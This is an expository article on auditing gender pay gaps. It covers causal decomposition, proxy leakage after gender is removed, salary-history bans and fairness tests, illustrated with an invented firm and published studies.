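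Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) propose a standard causal diagram in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. It has four boxes, which stand for gender, pay, background factors such as age, and mediators such as occupation, through which gender may influence pay. One arrow runs directly from gender to pay, and a second path runs from gender through the mediators to pay. Arrows also run from the background factors to the mediators and to pay. A dashed line with a head at each end joins gender and the background factors, meaning that the two may vary together for some unrecorded reason, though neither causes the other.

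The direct effect follows the straight arrow, and the indirect effect runs through the mediators. The spurious effect comes through the dashed line. To define them, let pay(*g*, *h*) be what a person would earn if their gender were *g* while their mediators took the values they would have had under gender *h*. For example, pay(man, woman) is what a woman would earn if her employer paid her as a man but she kept her present occupation and grade. Then:

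direct = average over women of [pay(man, woman) − pay(woman, woman)]

indirect = average over women of [pay(man, man) − pay(man, woman)]

spurious = average over men of pay(man, man) − average over women of pay(man, man)

When the three effects are added, the middle terms cancel, leaving men's actual average pay minus women's, which is the raw gap. Plečko and Bareinboim give the indirect and spurious effects the opposite signs from those used here and subtract them from the direct effect, which gives the same result.

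Nobody can observe what a woman would have earned as a man. If the diagram is right and no important cause is missing from the data, however, an analyst can calculate all three effects from recorded averages and shares. Write *b* for a combination of background factors, *m* for a combination of mediators, E for an average and P for a share:

direct = Σ [E(pay | man, *b*, *m*) − E(pay | woman, *b*, *m*)] × P(*b*, *m* | woman)

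indirect = Σ E(pay | man, *b*, *m*) × [P(*m* | man, *b*) − P(*m* | woman, *b*)] × P(*b* | woman)

spurious = Σ E(pay | man, *b*) × [P(*b* | man) − P(*b* | woman)]

The formula for the direct effect compares each woman with men who have the same recorded background, job and grade. This is the unexplained part of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with men as the reference group, but without assuming that pay is linear in those characteristics. The indirect and spurious effects together make up the explained part.

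At the invented firm, treating seniority as a mediator gives a direct effect of 5, an indirect effect of 6 and a spurious effect of 0. But the firm might have promoted people strictly by age, and its older staff might be mostly men only because it once bought a company with an older, mostly male workforce. Seniority would then reflect only age, a background factor, and the 6 would be spurious. The salaries and the arithmetic would be the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell whether the 6 is indirect or spurious only by knowing how people became senior.

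Some researchers object to imagining a change in a person's gender while other things stay the same. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) offers a causal interpretation that changes the explanatory variables instead. Under this interpretation, the firm's 6 is how much the gap would shrink if women held senior posts as often as men and the pay rule stayed the same. An employer can act on that, and it doesn't require imagining the same person with a different gender.

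The definitions also don't determine which effects are unfair. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023), the choice of which causal paths count as a legitimate "business necessity" comes from outside the data, usually from law and social consensus.

### Salaries of US government employees

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to 2018 census data on people they describe as US government employees. The men earned about $14,000 more a year than the women. The background factors were age, race and nationality. The mediators were marital and family status, education and work-related information such as hours and occupation. *Census Dataset Analysis*, a web page that demonstrates their software, repeats the analysis on 20,000 rows. The margins in the table are for 95 percent intervals.

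| Part of the gap | Published analysis | Rerun on 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 ± $1,049 | $10,891 ± $443 |
| Indirect | $5,126 ± $778 | $5,190 ± $342 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 ± $955 | −$1,027 ± $435 |
| Raw gap | about $14,000 | $15,054 |

The negative spurious effect means that the men's mix of ages, races and other background factors would, on its own, have given them slightly lower pay than the women. The parts add up exactly to the gap in the rerun, but the published parts sum to $13,431, a little below the rounded gap. The published direct and indirect effects average a change from female to male with one from male to female, while the rerun uses a single direction. In both analyses, about 70 percent of the gap is direct.

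The data don't support Plečko and Bareinboim's treatment of the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, because the table has no column for grade or length of service. A department head and a recent recruit with the same occupation code count as doing the same job. If men hold more of the higher grades, some of the $9,980 belongs in the indirect effect. The intervals don't account for this because they measure only sampling error, so adding rows would narrow them without fixing the problem.

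Their reading of the indirect effect as evidence of disparate impact also depends on treating none of the mediators, including hours and weeks worked, as a business necessity. Many employers would say that paying more for more hours is legitimate, and would want that portion taken out of the $5,126 before anyone used the figure against them.

### Two opposite results from Adult

An analysis of Adult by Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) shows how much the results depend on which columns the analyst picks. Their paper, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, describes software they built that calculates the three effects and has a language model write up the results. They used the rebuilt version of Adult and measured how much more likely women were than men to have an income of $50,000 or less.

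In one example, they used education as the background factor and weekly hours, grouped into 20-hour bands, as the mediator. The income gap was about 19 percentage points, of which about 16 were direct. Taken at face value, this suggests that most of the gap is a direct effect of gender.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that gender doesn't influence education, since the model allows no arrow from gender to a background factor. Plečko and Bareinboim, by contrast, give educational level as an example of a mediator. This assumption matters little here, because treating education as a mediator could shift only part of the remaining 3 points. The second, more important assumption is that nothing outside education and hours connects gender with income. Adult also records age, occupation and marital status, which this example leaves out, so any part of the gap that runs through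 them is counted in the direct effect.

Berarducci and colleagues then added occupation as a mediator and replaced education with two background factors, native country and relationship (the column for family role). This time the gap was 17.4 points and the direct effect was −0.5, very slightly in women's favour. The spurious effect was 16.8 points, or 97 percent of the gap, and nearly all of it came from relationship. They concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

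That conclusion doesn't follow, because the relationship variable can't be a background factor. Gender largely determines whether the census calls a married person a husband or a wife, and marriage and children may affect men's and women's careers differently. If relationship were a mediator, almost the whole gap would count as an effect of gender, since native country contributes practically nothing. Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* when they split Adult's income gap between White and non-White people. They treated marital status as a background factor, whereas the government analysis treats it as a mediator. They found that more than half of the 10.4-point gap was spurious and only 1.5 points were direct.

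The relationship column causes a second problem. The formulas compare men and women with the same values, but about 40 percent of the people in Adult are husbands, and practically none of them are women. This violates positivity, the requirement that every combination of values include both groups. When a group is missing, Berarducci and colleagues' software adds one imaginary person for each possible outcome. Where there are no women, it therefore estimates that 50 percent of women have low incomes, which is close to the actual share of about 55 percent among Adult's husbands. The near-zero direct effect is probably partly an artefact of this. Another warning sign is that the raw gap fell from about 19 points to 17, even though it should be a simple difference between two shares, whatever other columns the analyst selects.

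An auditor can't determine from either example how much of the pay gap in Adult is due to discrimination. Even with a perfect choice of columns, this would be hard to determine because the target depends on joint tax returns. The software's user must sort the columns into background factors and mediators, and if the user sorts them wrongly, a language model can still write a fluent and confident report based on that sorting.

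### When the causal assumptions fail

How much an unrecorded cause limits the audit depends on which variables it affects. If ambition affects both promotion and pay but no column records it, the auditor can still calculate the spurious effect and the combined direct and indirect effect, but can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one. If the unrecorded factor affects both pay and a background factor, or both a mediator and either gender or a background factor, none of the three effects can be calculated from the grouped columns. Plečko and Bareinboim show that using individual columns instead of whole groups sometimes makes the calculation possible, but they know of no case where this works when an unrecorded factor affects both gender and pay.

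Other factors may be linked to both gender and pay in payroll data because, although a person's sex is close to random at birth, the people on a payroll aren't a random selection of the population. *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (2020) notes that gender is not necessarily random within the institutions it studied, so it adjusts for parents' education and other background factors. *Conditional Independence Tests*, a companion page to the government analysis, reports that sex is associated with both age and race in those data. Being a woman doesn't change anyone's race, so the link probably reflects who takes and keeps government jobs, and whatever draws people into those jobs may also affect their pay.

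An auditor who doubts the assumptions can report a range instead of a single figure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents an algorithm for this. It finds the causal diagrams that fit the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, allows for unrecorded causes in the rest, and returns the range of effects that remain plausible. It was tested on COMPAS, the Florida criminal records, rather than on pay. A pay auditor can do a rougher version by hand, recalculating the split with each disputed column treated as a background factor, treated as a mediator, and left out, then publishing all the results. For Adult, the two published choices of columns alone give direct effects ranging from about 16 points to slightly below zero.

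## How the gap reaches predictions after gender is removed

A common response to a pay gap in training data is to delete the gender column, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. The model then makes the same prediction for two people whose records differ only in gender. But *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) concludes that insurance prices calculated this way still discriminate indirectly, and the same happens with pay predictions. For a linear model, an auditor can calculate how much of the gap remains in the predictions.

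### The invented firm without its gender column

When gender is included as a feature, ordinary least squares makes the errors add up to zero over all workers and over the men alone, since otherwise a small change to the constant or the gender coefficient would reduce the sum of squared errors. The women's errors must then add up to zero too. The average prediction for each gender therefore equals its actual average pay, which is 57 for the firm's men and 46 for its women. The predicted gap is 11, and it would be 11 even if the other features were useless.

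Now delete gender and keep only seniority. The model can make just two different predictions, so it predicts the average pay of each grade:

predicted pay = 41.82 + 21.52 (if senior)

This is the line fitted to all staff in the decomposition. Its seniority premium again exceeds the true 20 because it includes part of the reward for being male. The average prediction is 54.73 for men and 48.27 for women, a gap of 6.45.

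Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that affects the target, features correlated with that variable absorb part of its effect.

Adding the career-break column makes the distortion easier to see:

predicted pay = 42.60 + 21.25 (if senior) − 2.20 (if career break)

The firm doesn't pay anyone less for having taken a break. But 50 of the 60 people who took one are women, so a worker who took a break probably doesn't receive the male premium, and the model subtracts 2.20 from that worker's predicted salary. The predicted gap rises to 7.26.

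The model now penalises some men as well. A senior man who took a break earns 65, but the model predicts 61.64. A senior woman who never took one earns 60, and the model predicts 63.85. If the personnel department used these predictions as salary offers, deleting gender would raise her offer and lower his.

### How much of the penalty gets through

The firm's results follow from a general formula. Suppose that

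pay = a + b × x + d × male + error

where x stands for the other features, "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the error is uncorrelated with both. The penalty for being a woman is d, and it is the same for everyone. With several features, b × x is a sum with one term for each.

First, use least squares to predict gender from the other features. This splits the "male" column into a fitted value, *m*, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with x. Substituting both into the pay equation gives

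pay = a + b × x + d × *m* + (d × remainder + error)

Nothing in the brackets is correlated with x, so a least-squares model without gender arrives at the rest of the equation:

prediction = a + b × x + d × *m*

Without anyone programming it to, a model trained without gender makes the predictions the developer would get by estimating from each worker's other features the probability that the worker is a man, then adding that fraction of the male premium.

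The gap in the predictions is the difference between men's and women's averages, and it has two parts:

predicted gap = b × (men's average x − women's average x) + d × (men's average *m* − women's average *m*)

The last bracket has a simple value. The difference between two groups' averages on any quantity equals its covariance with group membership, divided by the product of the two groups' shares of the population. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, build their analysis of student models on an equivalent identity. Here the product of the shares is the variance of the "male" column. The covariance of *m* with "male" is just the variance of *m*, because the remainder is uncorrelated with *m*. The bracket is therefore the variance of *m* divided by the variance of "male", which is the R-squared of the regression that predicts gender. R-squared is 0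 when the features contain no linear information about gender and 1 when they identify it exactly. So

predicted gap = part due to the other features at their true coefficients + d × R-squared

At the invented firm, the first part is 20 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 6, and d is 5.

| Features in the pay model | R-squared for gender | Part due to other features | Penalty × R-squared | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
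| Seniority | 0.091 | 6 | 0.45 | 6.45 |
| Seniority and career break | 0.251 | 6 | 1.26 | 7.26 |
| Seniority and gender | 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The formula shows why a low R-squared isn't enough to rule out a gap in a model's predictions. Seniority predicts gender poorly at this firm, yet even with gender deleted, the model that uses only seniority keeps 59 percent of the raw gap, because men hold more of the senior posts and the firm pays more for those posts.

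A high R-squared can also be harmless. If the firm paid no male premium, d would be zero, and so would the coefficient on the career-break column, no matter how many of the people with breaks were women.

### Predicting gender as an audit step

An auditor can apply the formula by training a second model to predict gender from the same features the pay model uses. The auditor then multiplies the second model's R-squared, measured on rows it didn't train on, by the adjusted pay gap for the same features to estimate how much of the penalty reaches the predictions. Repeating this with one feature left out at a time shows which features matter most. At the firm, leaving out the career break cuts R-squared from 0.251 to 0.091.

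The calculation is slightly different for decision trees and neural networks. A decision tree sorts workers into small groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts each group's average pay. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple curves. Both can approximate the average pay for any combination of features. If the male premium d is the same for everyone and the model fits well, its prediction contains d multiplied by the probability that a person with those features is a man. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) derives the same result for insurance, where pricing without a protected attribute implicitly infers it from the rest of the application.

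The auditor replaces the linear R-squared with the average predicted probability of being a man among the men minus the average among the women. Medical statisticians use this difference to judge how well a risk score separates patients from other people. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) shows that, whatever the shape of the probabilities' distribution, the difference equals their variance divided by the product of their mean and one minus their mean. This is the ratio derived above, with probabilities in place of linear fitted values. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, treats the difference as a version of R-squared for logistic regression. At the firm, a tree that separates all four combinations of seniority and career break gives a difference of 0.253, barely more than the linear R-squared of 0.251, and the predicted gap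 is again 7.26.

The two measures can differ much more. Suppose the men in a firm work nights in the warehouse or days in the office, the women work days in the warehouse or nights in the office, and the four groups are the same size. Neither shift nor workplace predicts gender by itself, so the linear R-squared is zero, but a decision tree that uses both identifies everyone's gender. The model that predicts gender should therefore be at least as flexible as the one that predicts pay.

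A pay model sometimes uses less of the available information than the formula assumes. A decision tree limited to one split will use seniority and ignore the career break, so its predicted gap is 6.45 even when both columns are available. In neural networks, information about a group can also reach the predictions by more than one route. Hounzinhin and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. When they erased the group signal from the network's internal record of the student, most of the gap between two groups of students remained in the predictions, because the network also used information about which skill the next question tested.

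The problem is more serious when the penalty isn't the same for everyone. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), which uses police searches as its example, shows that more bias in the data can then move the gap in opposite directions in a model that includes the group and one that doesn't. The same happens in the invented firm if it cuts the pay of its 15 senior women without a career break by 10 each. The actual gap widens from 11 to 12.5. A gender-blind tree, however, groups those women with 54 men, so the predicted pay of all 69 falls by 2.17. This lowers men's average prediction by 1.17 and women's by only 0.33. The predicted gap therefore narrows from 7.26 to 6.42, and an auditor who looked only at the predictions would conclude that the firm had become fairer.

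Another test for proxies compares a feature's coefficient in models trained with and without the protected attribute. This test would flag the career break as a proxy, since its coefficient is 0 with gender included and −2.20 without it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces the test to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission and explains why it is unreliable for many machine-learning methods. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, may give two equally useful and closely related features coefficients of 0.5 each, then give one of them a coefficient of 1 when the other is removed. Lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, may drop either feature almost arbitrarily. Predicting gender directly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a method distributes weight between features.

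### Proxies in real pay data

Family columns are among the strongest proxies for gender. In the Adult dataset, 45 percent of people are husbands or wives, and their gender can be inferred from the relationship column alone. Treating husbands as men, wives as women and everyone else as one group predicts gender with an R-squared of about 0.38. If gender carried a fixed penalty in that dataset, these three categories would be enough to pass more than a third of it on to a model's predictions.

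Besse and colleagues deleted gender from Adult and retrained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a gradient boosting model, which adds together many small trees. Accuracy and the ratio of women's to men's high-income predictions barely changed for all three. Training on equal numbers of men and women, with gender still included, didn't help much either. The invented firm also has equal numbers of men and women, and in both cases the gap persists because average pay still differs.

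Besse and colleagues infer that the models reconstructed gender from the other columns. By the formula, deleting gender would also change little, even if no other column revealed it, if the penalty were close to zero. This would be the case if the other features, at their true coefficients, accounted for nearly all of Adult's gap. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but an auditor could by estimating the penalty and the R-squared separately.

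Working hours are harder to classify because a model needs them to predict annual pay, but they can also act as a proxy for gender. If women hold most of the part-time jobs, a gender-blind model may give part-time workers a lower hourly rate than the employer's pay rule does, just as it penalised career breaks.

Job titles alone can account for much of a pay gap. Wang and Sterling (2023), in *Setting Up the Gap?*, analysed 294,650 job offers that people had entered on PayScale, a salary-comparison website, between 2017 and 2020. Women's offers were about 22 percent lower than men's after adjusting for experience, education and minority status, but 6 percent lower after also adjusting for industry, occupation, job title and employer. A model given the job and employer would therefore reproduce most of the difference without inferring gender, and would add some of the remaining 6 percent.

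Free text contains more clues about gender. A résumé may mention a women's college, a women's football team or a period of maternity leave, and the applicant's first name usually appears at the top. A developer can remove the obvious words, but a model that reads the whole document can combine many weak clues, such as a degree subject, a hobby and the dates of an employment gap.

Deleting every proxy for gender isn't realistic, because almost any feature on which men and women differ is one, including seniority at the invented firm. A model without such features would have very little information about the job.

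### Why training may need the gender column

Žliobaitė (2017) argues in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that developers should keep the protected attribute during training but leave it out of the final model that makes decisions. Without the attribute during training, they can't work out how much of an observed inequality has a legitimate explanation. Žliobaitė reports that lawyers nevertheless favour removing the attribute, and warns that a ban on collecting sensitive data could leave developers unable to guarantee that their models don't discriminate.

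At the invented firm, for example, a model trained with gender subtracts nothing for a career break. A model trained without it subtracts 2.20, and nothing in the remaining columns shows that this penalty is due to something else. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, give a linear example in which a predictor with no direct effect of the protected attribute keeps the other feature at its true coefficient. A developer who has trained with gender can aim for the same result by neutralising the gender term before deploying the model.

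If the firm's 5 came from unrecorded professional certificates, as in the earlier example, training with gender would still give career breaks their correct coefficient of zero, but it wouldn't show that the 5 had a legitimate explanation.

Collecting gender also raises a reasonable privacy objection, because applicants may not trust an employer to ignore it. An employer can reduce the risk by storing the gender column separately and keeping it from the people who make offers. But without any gender data, an auditor can't calculate the predicted gap or the R-squared.

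### Previous salary

A candidate's previous salary can contain an earlier employer's full gender penalty. Suppose the invented firm records what each worker earned in their last job, at the same grade, and that every former employer used the same pay rule. Among senior workers, those who earned 65 must then be men and those who earned 60 must be women. Seniority and previous salary together identify gender exactly, so R-squared is 1 and a model without a gender column predicts the whole gap of 11.

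Real salaries are a weaker indicator of gender because they differ for many other reasons. If previous salaries also had random variation unrelated to current pay, with a standard deviation of 5, R-squared would fall to 0.26 and the predicted gap to 7.30.

An employer can pass the penalty on without a trained model. If it offers every recruit 10 percent more than their last salary, it would pay the senior man 71.5 and the senior woman 66. The gap in money grows from 5 to 5.5, even if nobody at the new employer considers gender or would otherwise have paid her less.

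When employers rely on past pay, they can carry a gap in initial offers into later salaries. In Wang and Sterling's data, men's offers averaged $79,580 and women's $61,533. The adjusted gap was 1.9 percent for people with no work experience and rose to 13.1 percent for those with 26 to 30 years. Reliance on past pay would produce a rise like this, but so would slower promotion or differences in experience that the data don't record. The data cover only people who chose to use the website, and some employers may already have known the candidate's last salary.

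An experiment gives more direct evidence of how employers use the figure. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) hired hundreds of recruiters to assess more than 2,000 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters didn't know that the job and the applicants were fictitious. The researchers randomly varied whether the form asked for current salary, whether candidates disclosed it, and how much the candidates earned. Each extra dollar of disclosed salary raised the recruiters' offer by 68 cents.

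Recruiters discounted the extra money that men earned because of the gender gap, raising men's offers by 48 cents for each dollar of it. If recruiters treated the invented firm's premium of 5 the same way, a man would keep about 2.4 of it at his next job. The abstract of the published version, *Salary History and Employer Demand* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2025), instead focuses on the finding that extra disclosed dollars raise offers similarly for men and women. The size of the discount is therefore less certain than that past pay affects offers.

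A gender-blind linear model applies the same coefficient to every dollar of previous salary, whether the dollar came from skill, a generous employer or being a man. A recruiter who knows a candidate's gender can allow for its effect on previous salary.

Employers have reason to want a candidate's salary history because it helps them judge how much they must offer. In the 2023 draft, each extra dollar disclosed raised recruiters' estimates of a candidate's competing offers by 77 cents and the amount they were willing to pay by 65 cents. But a woman may accept a low offer because her last employer underpaid her, and a model can use her salary history to predict correctly that she will. Recruiters were also less likely to call back candidates who disclosed high salaries.

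### What happened when employers could not ask

Many American states have passed laws to break the link between past and future pay. These salary-history bans forbid employers to ask applicants what they earn, or to get the figure from elsewhere, before making an offer that includes pay. Applicants may still volunteer it. Tunc (2025), in *The Effect of Salary History Bans on Labor Market Reattachment*, counts 22 states with bans by May 2025, though a few of the bans cover only public employers. Because states acted at different times, economists can compare changes in pay in places with and without a ban.

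The most favourable results come from people who changed jobs. In *Perpetuating wage inequality*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2024) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and subtracted any rise in the pay of workers who stayed in their jobs. After a ban, private-sector job changers earned about 4 percent more, with larger gains for women (6.2 percent) and non-white workers (5.8 percent). In a summary of the work, Bessen and colleagues estimated that these two groups' gains equalled 40 to 67 percent of the pay gap that remained after adjustment.

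Studies of the wider workforce found smaller benefits. *US Salary History Bans* (2022) estimates that bans narrowed the gender gap in hourly wages by 2 percentage points. *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap* (Hansen and McNichols, 2020) found that the ratio of women's to men's earnings rose by 1 percent, mainly because of people who had recently switched jobs. Smaller effects make sense because a ban does little for someone who stays with the same employer.

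Other studies did not find that salary history bans narrowed the gap. In the March 2026 revision of *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps*, Sran, Vetter and Walsh (2020) report that wages rose for both men and women, the gap among new hires didn't narrow and the overall gap widened. They attribute part of the widening to a fall in job switching, which was larger for women. Tunc's review lists an earlier version of the paper as finding a narrower gap, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the data or methods. Jesse Davis, who co-wrote another study, told the Kenan Institute that employers who didn't know applicants' past salaries made more cautious offers, which lowered new hires' pay and had little effect on the gender gap. Bessen and colleagues object that Davis's team relied partly on public employees, whose pay grades leave less room for bargaining.

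Tunc's own results are the least favourable. Among people who had lost their jobs involuntarily, women's weekly earnings fell by 14.5 percent after a ban, and their time out of work lengthened by 37.6 percent, or nearly seven weeks. Men's earnings rose by 9.5 percent, though the evidence for this is weaker. Tunc suggests that women are less likely to volunteer their past pay and that employers offer less to people who stay silent, but the data don't show who disclosed. The estimate for women's earnings needs confirmation before anyone generalises from it, because the effect is very large for a rule about one question and people who have just lost a job aren't typical of people changing jobs.

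The studies suggest that past pay carries some of the gender gap from one job to the next, particularly for women who change jobs by choice. They leave open whether a salary history ban narrows the gap overall, partly because people change their behaviour under a ban. Barach and Horton, in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, ran a field experiment that hid past pay from some employers. Tunc's review cites it among evidence that employers who can't see past pay consider more applicants and examine them more closely. A trained model doesn't make these adjustments when a developer deletes a column from its data.

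If an application form has an optional salary box, an empty box is also a weak proxy for gender. IZA's *Do salary history bans really help level the playing field* summarises a survey in which 28 percent of workers said they disclose their salary without being asked, and men were 12 percentage points more likely to do so than women. With equal numbers of men and women, those figures imply an R-squared of only about 0.02 between gender and disclosure, so the blank alone would pass on about 2 percent of a fixed penalty. The amounts people enter could pass on far more.

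## Testing whether a trained model copies or widens the gap

An auditor can measure how much of the pay gap a trained model repeats. Auditors usually run the model on held-out data, meaning workers left out of training, and compare its predictions with what those workers earned. A flexible model can memorise the workers it trained on, so its predictions for them are a poor guide to how it will treat new applicants. Changing the gender field is the simplest test but misses the most, and no single test is enough.

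### Predicted gaps and signed errors

A first test is to subtract women's average prediction from men's and compare the result with the actual gap in the same rows. If the invented firm's held-out rows have the same mix of staff as its payroll, the model with seniority and gender copies the whole gap of 11, while the seniority-only model predicts a gap of 6.45.

The next test shows whom the errors favour. A signed error is the prediction minus the person's actual pay, so it is negative when the model guesses too low. The seniority-only model's average signed error is −2.27 for men and +2.27 for women. This test fits together with the first, because

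predicted gap = actual gap + men's average signed error − women's average signed error

which here is 11 − 2.27 − 2.27, or about 6.45.

An audit needs to compare the signs of the errors as well as their sizes, because the model misses by an average of 2.27 for both men and women, but in opposite directions. The average over all staff hides this pattern because the errors cancel out. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes the same effect in a different field. A classifier can be right on average for a whole collection of texts and still shrink the difference between news and party manifestos, because it misses some of the reasons they differ.

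Tests based on errors treat recorded pay as the right answer, so a model that makes no errors passes all of them. The firm's model with seniority and gender passes them while repeating the whole gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds in simulations of lending that enforcing error-based criteria fails when the recorded outcome is biased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Amazon, which trained a résumé-rating tool on ten years of its own hiring records that were accurate but reflected an unjust history.

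### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

When the model answers yes or no, the auditor can check demographic parity, which compares the share of yes answers among all men and all women, and equal opportunity, which compares that share only among those who really are above the threshold. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the model wrongly answers yes for the same share of men and women below the threshold. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports all three.

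Here are the results for the invented firm at thresholds of 42 and 50. The model that uses seniority and gender makes no mistakes, so its predicted shares equal the true shares.

| Model and threshold | Men predicted above | Women predicted above | High-earning men found | High-earning women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority and gender, 42 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Seniority only, 42 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
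| Seniority and gender, 50 | 60% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Seniority only, 50 | 60% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the model violates the two criteria in opposite directions. It predicts high earnings for a smaller share of women than men, which violates demographic parity by 30 points. But it misses 40 percent of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women, which violates equal opportunity by 40 points in women's favour. The criteria unavoidably conflict when the groups really differ, because a perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity by exactly the gap in the data. Equal opportunity helps the auditor find out which group bears the model's mistakes. To find out whether the model repeats the gap, the auditor needs to compare the difference in predicted rates with the difference in the records.

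A pay model may wrongly predict high salaries for a larger share of lower-paid men than of lower-paid women. This difference in false positive rates needs careful interpretation, because the model may be reflecting the gap in the data without exaggerating it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical tool predicts from people's stride whether they are tall. The tool is calibrated, so among people given a 70 percent chance of being tall, 70 percent are. It still wrongly flags a larger share of the shorter men than of the shorter women, because men have longer strides on average.

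An auditor should report the gap both in percentage points and as a ratio, because the two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the Adult records, 30.4 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women have an income above $50,000. The models Naidu trained on Adult predict such an income for 25 to 26 percent of men and 5 to 7 percent of women. The difference is 19.5 points in the records and between 18 and 21 in the predictions, so in points the models roughly copy the gap. But women's share is 0.36 of men's in the records and only 0.19 to 0.28 in the predictions, so as a ratio the models widen it.

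A pass or fail verdict hides this kind of detail, and it can also change with how the computer does the arithmetic. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied the arithmetic while keeping the model, the records and the threshold fixed. In one audit, a language model predicted from census records whether people had jobs. At full precision, the shares of men and women it predicted had jobs differed by 5.67 percentage points, which failed a tolerance of 5. In a compressed 8-bit version, the gap was 4.17 points, which passed. However, the compressed version also predicted jobs for 54 percent of people, up from 45, and it failed again when Zhang and Chu made it predict jobs for as many people as before. Milder changes in precision altered some people's results but no verdict in the main tests. Whenever a verdict changed at the fixed thresholds, the gap's sampling interval included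 the tolerance, so an auditor can largely avoid this problem by publishing the gap with its interval.

### Searching subgroups

A gap across a whole population can hide a larger or opposite gap in part of it. In Berkeley's graduate admissions data from 1973, 32 percent of women and 48 percent of men got in, yet the only department with a significant difference favoured women.

An auditor can't check every combination of age, job and education by hand, and some combinations will show a large gap by chance. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that addresses both problems. The tool splits the data in two. In one half, it divides people by whichever recorded fact gives groups with the strongest average link between gender and the outcome, then divides those groups again, ignoring any with fewer than 100 people. In the other half, it checks whether each link is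 still there, and it requires stronger evidence the more groups it tests. In a trial on about a million synthetic people with ten planted disparities, the tool often missed weak effects in small groups but reported no false disparities.

On Adult, the tool found 108 candidate groups for race and gender together, confirmed 57 and reported ten. These are the results for gender.

| Group | People | Women above $50,000 | Men above $50,000 | Difference | Women's share ÷ men's |
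|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test half | 24,421 | 10.8% | 30.0% | 19.2 points | 0.36 |
| Aged 47 or over, education 9 to 11 | 1,371 | 11.9% | 44.2% | 32.3 points | 0.27 |
| Education 12 or more | 6,791 | 23.6% | 54.2% | 30.6 points | 0.44 |

Tramèr and colleagues read the education numbers as years of schooling, but they are codes. In the Adult dataset, 9 is a high-school diploma and 12 is an academic associate degree. The older group therefore consists of people whose highest level of education is a high-school diploma, some college or a vocational degree.

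The team was surprised that highly educated women were among the most disadvantaged, but this finding depends on measuring the gap in points. Measured as a ratio, their gap with men is smaller than the gap for women in general. The result for the older group holds on both measures, though the Adult dataset's reliance on joint tax returns may exaggerate it.

These figures describe recorded incomes, so they show where a model is likely to have a large gap, but not that any model has one. To audit a model, the developer gives the tool the model's predictions or errors instead of the incomes. The team did this with a model that predicts hospital visits and found that its errors were larger for older patients, especially those who had previously needed urgent care.

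### Changing the gender field

The last test is the easiest to explain to a manager. The auditor changes "female" to "male" in each woman's row, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. In the firm's model with seniority and gender, this change raises every woman's prediction by 5, which is the direct effect of gender. The test doesn't detect the other 6 of the gap, which comes from seniority.

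The test misses any gap that the model produces through proxies. The model that uses seniority and career breaks has no gender field to change, so the test finds no effect, although the model still predicts a gap of 7.26. A developer whose model fails the test can therefore pass it by deleting the gender column and retraining.

Changing one field can also create unrealistic records. In Adult, changing sex from male to female without changing the relationship column can produce a woman listed as a husband. The training data contains practically no such rows, so the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary.

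Jay Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, adapts the test to review individual decisions. Using the Adult dataset as a stand-in for hiring, Barach resets each person's sex, race and age group to a common baseline, scores the person again and flags any decision that changes. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that the tool ranks highest finds 55 percent of the people it counts as harmed, compared with 6 percent if reviewers choose by group. But the tool counts people as harmed only if changing those same three fields would reverse their rejection, so the comparison doesn't cover people whom the model marks down through a proxy. Barach acknowledges that correcting the flagged decisions substantially improved the ratio between groups but didn't equalise it, because the features labelled as merit (education, weekly hours and type of employer) still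 carried information about the protected attributes.

### How a yes-or-no answer widens a gap

Bias amplification means that the gap in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in its training data. It can happen without any fault in the data or the training. Suppose that 55 percent of men and 45 percent of women in some job earn more than a certain amount, and a classifier has to predict who does from gender alone. If it always picks the more likely outcome, it will predict that every man earns more than that amount and that no woman does, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

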